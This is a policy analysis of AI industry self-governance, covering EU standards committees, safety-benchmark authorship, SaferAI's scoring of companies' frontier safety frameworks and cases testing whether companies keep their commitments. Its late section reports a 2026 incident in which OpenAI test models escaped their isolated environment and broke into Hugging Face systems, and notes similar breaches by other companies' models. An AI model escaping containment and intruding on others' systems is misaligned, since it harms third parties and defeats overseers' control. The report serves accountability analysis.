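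Company practice can still shape what the Code requires, through its repeated references to the "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues write that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, and that their frameworks must meet it too. Someone has to define that standard, and the FMF's reports are among the few documents that describe in detail what leading developers do. A company could tell the AI Office that its use of outside assessors matched those reports, and officials would need other evidence to show that better practice existed. There is no public example of this so far. The references could also make the rules stricter, because a developer that adopts a better method raises the state of the art for its rivals.

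In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum has dealt directly with the bodies that draft standards. According to its own list, it became a founding member of the consortium around the government's AI Safety Institute in February 2024. In September 2025 it commented on the outline of a testing and evaluation standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is unknown whether its membership or comments changed NIST's text.

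### Who sits on the European standards committee

Companies' role in drafting standards is easier to see in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which writes standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, and works on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, rather than on frontier models as such. If the European Commission approves one of its standards and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

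CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources. It found 143 people who apparently took part:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, and Amazon had two. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so the size of the corporate group is uncertain.

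The count includes only people who advertised their membership or whose colleagues did, while the Commission put the full number at more than 200. Company staff and consultants may well be keener than officials to mention such work on LinkedIn, which could skew the count toward them, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias.

The Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share of the committee's experts. In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It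 based this on a questionnaire that a task group of the committee had launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed in between, or people who cared about diversity may have been more likely to respond. Corporate Europe Observatory might also count some of the "independents" as consultants. Outsiders cannot check the results, which are on a members-only platform, and the Commission says that it can see only which national body appointed each expert on the membership list.

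Head counts are also a poor guide to power. Experts debate the text in working groups, but national delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. Industry made up more than half of the committees that prepare the French, British and Dutch positions, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points in a meeting and turned out to share a line manager.

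Public-interest groups have some influence on standard-setting. The EU pays four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, to take part, though they have no vote. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gives the best direct testimony that company documents become standards. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it, which lets them frame the discussion. The closer the final standard is to their policy, the less it costs them to comply.

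In one case, though, a company-edited text came close to acquiring legal weight before the European Commission used its power to refuse it. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality-management standard under the AI Act. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it addresses risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed the committee by more than a year.

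Secrecy makes it hard to know how typical this case is. The committee's minutes are not public, and its code of conduct forbids members to reveal who said what. The Commission defends this secrecy by citing copyright, data protection and the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but said important questions about transparency remained, and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

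### A benchmark and its authors

Companies also help write tests that produce grades. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academic researchers, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. Testers give an AI system prompts from twelve hazard categories, ranging from violent crime to privacy, and grade the responses on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

Staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm worked on the test with civil society representatives and researchers from universities such as Stanford and Columbia. The first results covered models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had therefore helped write a test of their own products. They also covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

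MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass the test, but secrecy does not resolve where to set the boundaries between grades. The middle grade, Good, means roughly that a system gives unsafe responses as often as a reference built from the better small models that anyone can download. Buyers can use this scale to compare products, but not to judge whether the reference itself is safe enough.

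### The case for letting industry write

Only developers can examine an unreleased model in full, and they have run more dangerous-capability evaluations than anyone else, which gives industry's defenders a strong argument. The European Commission makes a similar argument for JTC 21, saying that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Applying the Commission's conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee would exclude every provider of AI systems.

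There is also precedent, as engineers have been writing standards for industry for more than a century. Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the practice, quotes the historians Yates and Murphy, who argue that engineers produced desirable standards faster than the market would have, in areas where governments were rarely willing to act.

This argument justifies giving developers a large part in the drafting. It is weaker for decisions that technical knowledge does not settle, such as how much help to a would-be attacker is "meaningful" or what level of risk is acceptable. Developers know most about how much help their models give, but the people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to decide how much help is too much. The precedent is also conditional, because recognised standards bodies let industry write standards under rules meant to stop any one interest from dominating.

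The World Trade Organization's principles for international standards call for transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. Consensus here means general agreement with no sustained opposition from an important interest; unanimity is not required. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers, also asks for a balance of interests and a right of appeal. For safety standards, its criterion has traditionally been that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats in the deciding group. European bodies must follow an EU regulation and their own procedures, which require CEN, for example, to consider comments and reply to them.

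| Safeguard | CEN and CENELEC | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Open to those who join a national standards body, usually for a fee | Membership for frontier developers only; outside experts join some discussions |
| Balance | A legal duty to involve small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups | No outside interest on the board |
| Comments | A public enquiry on each draft standard | An invitation to send feedback by email after publication |
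| Decision | A formal vote by national members | No published voting procedure |
| Outside check | Review by the Commission; possible objections from member states and the European Parliament | None |

The FMF would fail most of these tests. It can fairly reply that it describes practices and does not issue standards, so the rules for standards bodies do not apply to it. This reply holds as long as nobody treats the descriptions as standards, but people who need a standard may well use them while formal ones are lacking.

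Due process alone would not remove industry's influence. JTC 21 has nearly all the safeguards in the table and still faces a credible complaint of corporate dominance. But the safeguards let critics comment during the public enquiry or ask a government to object, and a complaint to the Ombudsman brought out facts about the committee that the Commission had not published before. By contrast, someone who thinks the FMF's advice on outside testing is too weak can email the FMF.

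Following such rules takes time. By February 2026 the Commission had cited no JTC 21 standards for the AI Act, and academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* said the standards would miss their August deadline. The FMF, by contrast, published four technical reports between April and August 2025. When models change every few months, a standard that takes three years to develop may describe tests that are no longer informative.

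The FMF could adopt some of the safeguards without that delay. It could publish its drafts without details that would help an attacker, allow a month for comments and explain which ones it rejected. It could also finish some work it has already announced. In August 2025 it acknowledged that other industries have many standards for third-party testing and planned a follow-up publication comparing its own categories with them, but its list of publications to the end of July 2026 does not include one.

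## What do the safety frameworks commit companies to?

Lawmakers and standards committees that build on the companies' safety frameworks need to know what those companies have promised, and the promises differ even where they cover the same danger. OpenAI's biology rule depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. METR's survey of December 2025 includes the corresponding lines from other frameworks:

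| Company | Threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to the expected harm, at severe scale, in reference scenarios |
| Magic | Guidance with which a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could make a new threat |
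| Microsoft (High level) | "Meaningful uplift" for a moderately skilled person working on a known threat, or for an expert working on a new one |
| G42 | Enabling someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or helping to design far more damaging ones |

Two companies could both truthfully report that a model is below their threshold and mean quite different things. Suppose a model helps a biology student plan every step of making a known pathogen, but the student would still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI might well decide that this model has reached the High threshold, because the help is meaningful. Under Magic's wording, the model is below the threshold because the student can't make the pathogen. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on the reference scenarios, which its threshold does not describe.

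### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

METR recorded which elements each framework contains. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored how firmly and precisely each company commits itself. They judged the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. With each score they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the sentence it thinks they misread.

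The criteria come from a risk-management framework that three of the six had proposed with other researchers in 2025. It adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: how the company finds known and unknown risks, and works out how they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would call for which safeguards;
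- risk treatment: its security, its safeguards against misuse, its measures against loss of control, and its checks that all of these still work;
- risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what the company publishes.

On each criterion a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the company does not mention the matter, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. A company scores higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" it. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

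### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
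| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any of the four groups, and some companies' frameworks were very uneven. xAI's framework set out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which no other company's framework did. Yet xAI scored 5% for risk treatment, and said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" when describing its security. Amazon, by contrast, described its security over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses.

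The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted, and three companies:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Company B | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Company C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best on each criterion | 80% | 60% | 70% |

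In this example, the median total is 30%, but a company that combined A's commitment on the first criterion with B's on the second would score 70%. In the actual study, the median is 18%, and combining the best score on each criterion gives a ceiling of 54%. The abstract puts the ceiling at 51%, apparently because the summary uses 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation. That figure is OpenAI's score for this group of criteria, and the best scores on each criterion in the group combine to 39%.

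The ceiling is good evidence against companies' claims that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one of their peers has already made each of them in writing. It is weaker evidence that a single company could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Strong commitments constrain a company little while its models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold. The ceiling is also probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that the researchers set too generously.

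G42, which came third overall, has the best scores for external audits and for a risk committee of senior managers. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. The scores may still be fair, since others can check them against the published reasoning, but a company has an obvious advantage if the organisation that marks its policy also helped to draft it.

### What an outsider could hold a company to

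Some of the 65 criteria matter more than others for external accountability, starting with a stated risk tolerance. SaferAI's example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve frameworks contains such a statement. OpenAI gives the size of the harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses) but not what probability of it the company would accept. If OpenAI released a High model whose safeguards still left a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a catastrophe, nobody could tell from the framework whether OpenAI had broken its own rule. xAI sets a much lower figure for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but also leaves out the probability. Nearly all the companies also scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk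 to accept, although the public would bear much of it.

The rules for safeguards have the same weakness. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, including resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and limiting some access to trusted users. But no company scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. Microsoft's framework, in a passage that METR quotes, argues that thresholds in words allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. That argument is fair for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, but less convincing for safeguards, because testers can count how often an attack succeeds, even if the count depends on their skill.

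A commitment to stop is probably the most important thing a framework can contain, but most companies hedge theirs with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's promise to stop was clearer, but it covered only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. Some other companies made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do.

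Companies can write precise commitments when they want to. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework based the timing of evaluations on both elapsed time and the amount of computing power used. An auditor with access to Naver's records could check whether it had kept to its schedule. xAI, however, said only that it "may" shut a system down, so nobody could show that it had broken that commitment by doing nothing.

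Stelling and colleagues gave six of the twelve companies 75% for explaining who decides on a release and on what basis. This suggests that the criticism in their summary, that the frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision, applies only to some companies. Where the answer is clear, executives usually have the final say. OpenAI makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination".

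A few companies give their board or a separate trust a way to intervene. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic sends its reports on capabilities and safeguards to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board. These bodies are all part of the companies' own governance, but they could still restrain an executive who wanted to release a model too early. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for oversight by a board committee.

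An internal auditor is a company employee who checks colleagues' work without reporting to them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audits of their AI risk management, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. More companies promised external audits. G42 promised one every year, and Anthropic promised one roughly every year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's auditor could confirm that staff wrote a report on a model's biological abilities and sent it to the chief executive, but would not have to judge whether the report was right.

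All twelve companies also scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The frameworks would allow a company to commission an outside test, dislike the result and keep it private, though its contracts with evaluators may give them more freedom. Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, but it made no equivalent promise to let outside testers publish.

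The frameworks also commit companies to little on risks that are new or poorly understood. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody had listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Anthropic, for instance, said it would develop "an affirmative case" for the safety of models that could pose this risk, but gave no plan for doing so.

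### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of companies' frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. In 2022 Anthropic described a practice of attacking its own models without a fixed list of dangers, which is one way to find unknown risks. The researchers gave Anthropic no credit for this because its framework doesn't mention the practice and the work might have been an experiment that the company later dropped. They defend relying on frameworks by arguing that a framework is a formal commitment, while system cards vary in detail even between models from one company.

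That is a sensible way to judge promises, but it doesn't rank companies well by safety. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, mainly because Meta's framework was more explicit about how its models could cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. OpenAI gets credit for having two levels, High and Critical, whether or not the threshold for High is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. A company could also earn a high score for external audits and then hire an auditor with no expertise in biology.

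Small differences in the overall scores mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three borderline judgments of this size could therefore account for Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI. The researchers reviewed the scores until they had few disagreements left, which makes the results consistent but doesn't show how closely another team would agree.

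A more basic objection is that the criteria come from industries that differ from AI. An airline can estimate the chance of a crash from the records of millions of flights. Nobody has comparable data on pandemics caused with the help of AI, so a company that had to state a probability might make one up. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "aspirational" and accept that analysing the risks of frontier models may require methods that don't exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from a research group at the University of Oxford, says that fields such as aviation and medical devices can offer useful, well-developed terms and practices. But it argues that existing standards for AI risk management are less suitable for frontier models, because standards bodies designed them before general-purpose AI and update them less often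 than companies revise their frameworks.

This objection is strongest for risk analysis and evaluation, where the peer ceiling is only 39%. It is much weaker for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. A company can appoint an internal auditor or a risk committee without a scientific advance. Microsoft and Amazon have long had such corporate functions but scored only 25% and 21%, so they had either not applied these functions to frontier AI or not documented doing so.

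Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for internal learning than for external accountability. They don't dismiss internal learning, and a company that is still finding out which tests and safeguards work has good reason to keep its options open. But outsiders can't enforce a commitment that says only what a company "may" do, or assess a safeguard it hasn't yet specified. This conclusion is more secure than the percentage scores because it rests on the frameworks' wording, which anyone can read. The researchers don't say which purpose the frameworks should serve, but California legislators have in effect chosen accountability by attaching fines to documents that companies wrote expecting more freedom.

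### Two other assessments

METR's survey gives a more favourable impression, mainly because its criteria are easier to meet. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it counted any company that stated an intention to set up oversight. It also listed Nvidia among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia's policy on halting no more than 25%. Both findings can be true, because a framework can mention a halt without committing the company to one.

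The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public sources and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The overall scores in the table below are on a scale from 0 to 4.3 (an A+).

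| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D- | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

The experts had many of the same complaints about the frameworks as Stelling and colleagues: few numerical thresholds, weak independent oversight, and leaders who can overrule their advisers. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", since the company had no defined body to make decisions, advise on them or audit them. They also criticised several companies for retreating from earlier promises to pause.

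This agreement is only partly independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. The experts did give their own grades, and placed Google DeepMind above Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published any framework but still received a D-, because the experts gave them a little credit for signing safety commitments and employing dedicated safety teams.

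The risk assessment grades cover the tests that companies have run, which SaferAI's study leaves out. According to the index, no company had run a human uplift trial, which compares how people perform with and without the model, on the flagship model under review. Such a trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model gives novices the "meaningful" help described in OpenAI's biology rule. Companies can use question sets and expert opinion instead, but these give only indirect evidence of what a novice could achieve.

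The index has weaknesses. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that call and still manage its risks well.

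### Which versions the assessors read

The three assessments don't all cover the same documents. Stelling and colleagues used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025), as did METR. For OpenAI, METR used version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025). For xAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the August 2025 version. They left out Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because they considered version 2.2 of the policy more comprehensive.

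Anthropic replaced version 2.2, the highest-scoring framework in the study, with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR's *Published company policies* lists later versions up to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's experts, whose evidence runs up to June 2026, commented on the changes in version 3.0.

Stelling and colleagues did not score the new policy, and its total is hard to guess. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, which would presumably lower the score. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets rules for external review of the company's risk reports, including how to choose the reviewers, what access they get and what their review contains, and these might offset some of that loss. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life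 Institute, so its current scores may differ from those in the study.

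## Do companies follow their frameworks when it costs them something?

A safety framework constrains a company only if it sometimes makes the company accept a real sacrifice, such as delaying a launch or using computing power for monitoring. Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of the frameworks, so their scores don't measure whether this happens. Outsiders have to compare what companies promise with what they do, and companies publish far more about their promises.

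### The White House commitments

The most systematic comparison covers the voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023, two months before the first framework appeared. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

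The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
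| Attacking their own models to find dangers | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper's abstract gives the score for model weights as 17%, but its results section gives 23%. The lower figure is probably right, because the higher one depends on full marks for Palantir, which the text lists among the companies that scored zero. The 92% score for watermarking overstates how well companies did, because those with no audio or image models got most of the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

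Companies tended to do best where compliance was easy or good for business. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, because a detailed account of a company's security could help someone steal its model weights. But for each indicator on weight security, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

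The six members of the FMF took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership improves conduct, because all six had also signed the commitments in the first round, and membership itself earned them credit on one of the indicators for sharing information. But Inflection also signed in the first round and scored only 37%, so early signing can't fully explain the gap.

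The study has two larger limits: a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it scored zero, and a company got full credit for a practice it would have adopted without any commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether their conduct changed at all. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is newer and also covers conduct, but it uses the institute's own indicators rather than each company's promises. Individual decisions are better evidence of whether companies keep their commitments when doing so is against their interests, although there are few such decisions and the companies chose how much to disclose about most of them.

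### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required level 3 for any model past its biological weapons threshold. Anthropic first applied level 3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said of someone trying to make a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

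The result was so uncertain that a company wanting to avoid the extra protections could have decided that its model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic chose the stricter reading without pressure from a public scandal. Of the available cases, this is the best evidence that a framework can work, though the burden was limited. Anthropic had to build and run the protections, but it still released the model. It did so without keeping a 2023 promise to define level 4 first, made in a version of the policy that a spokesperson called outdated.

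Outsiders could try to get past the new filters, but they could not inspect the security of the weights or repeat the tests behind the decision. Anthropic also had other reasons to act, since it sells its models partly on a reputation for safety and a biological attack planned with Claude would have been ruinous for it. The framework may have mainly affected the timing, because it required the safeguards to be ready when the model needed them.

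### Late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation once the model was generally available.

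Google was in a close race with its competitors, and to report on time it would have had to finish the safety report sooner or launch a few weeks later. The passages that Wang and colleagues quote from the commitment contain no deadline, so Google could fairly claim that it had not broken the commitment as written. But publishing a safety report after the launch gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. Wang and colleagues had scored Google at 86% for public reporting, using evidence that ended less than three months before this launch, so a good record did not guarantee a prompt report on the next model.

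Anyone can verify the delay from the two dates, but the dates don't show the reason for it. Google may have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write up the results, or it may have launched before finishing the tests, which would be much more serious.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In an attempt to solve the test's tasks, the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

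OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers this kind of test poorly because most of its rules depend on deployment. It applies to new or updated deployments that might reach a capability threshold, including agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. Apart from security controls, the High level in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misuse before an external release and safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment". Only the Critical level extends both kinds of safeguard to development. It is debatable whether many copies of a prototype working on test problems count as a large-scale internal deployment.

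Any framework that ties safeguards to measured ability is also partly circular. OpenAI has to run a test to learn how dangerous a model is, but the result may show that the test needed stronger containment. A company can avoid this by containing every test as if the model were the most dangerous kind, which is expensive, or by forecasting the result. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't specify how or when to make the forecast.

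Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to unexpected activity by OpenAI's models inside the company's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI found that its models had compromised an internal service. It took the service offline and made some repairs, but resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The framework commits OpenAI to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. OpenAI could claim that the repairs met this commitment, because the framework does not specify when it must stop a test. The company has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

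Some outside experts thought the incident should also have triggered the framework's strictest rule, which requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that on a plain reading the models had done so (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). But he conceded that the wording leaves room for dispute, since another way to reach Critical requires the model to find exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions about the threshold.

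A similar dispute had arisen in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Critics claimed that the company had not put the required safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. That phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible but lenient toward the company, and it would be harder to apply to the Hugging Face models, which reportedly worked on their own for days.

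Outsiders could check more here than in the other episodes. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI commented publicly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reported that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. However, Redwood Research explained that their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack, so it was not their job to judge whether OpenAI had followed its framework. In its first disclosure, OpenAI had promised to take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group under the framework,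 but both are the company's own bodies.

Since then OpenAI has said it will evaluate the alignment of models it uses only internally and define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. Other companies need such rules too. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

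### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI did apply its Critical rule to GPT-6 Astra, a model that it planned to sell and that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The main events took less than a month:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
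| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. OpenAI could argue that specifying those controls satisfied the rule. But the framework does not define the Critical standard, so OpenAI both set the condition for continuing and decided whether it had met it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that the High standard's wording would fit any level of danger.

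OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and there was no public sign of a new version when Astra came out. OpenAI had not promised an update, but the new version would have shown outsiders what to check.

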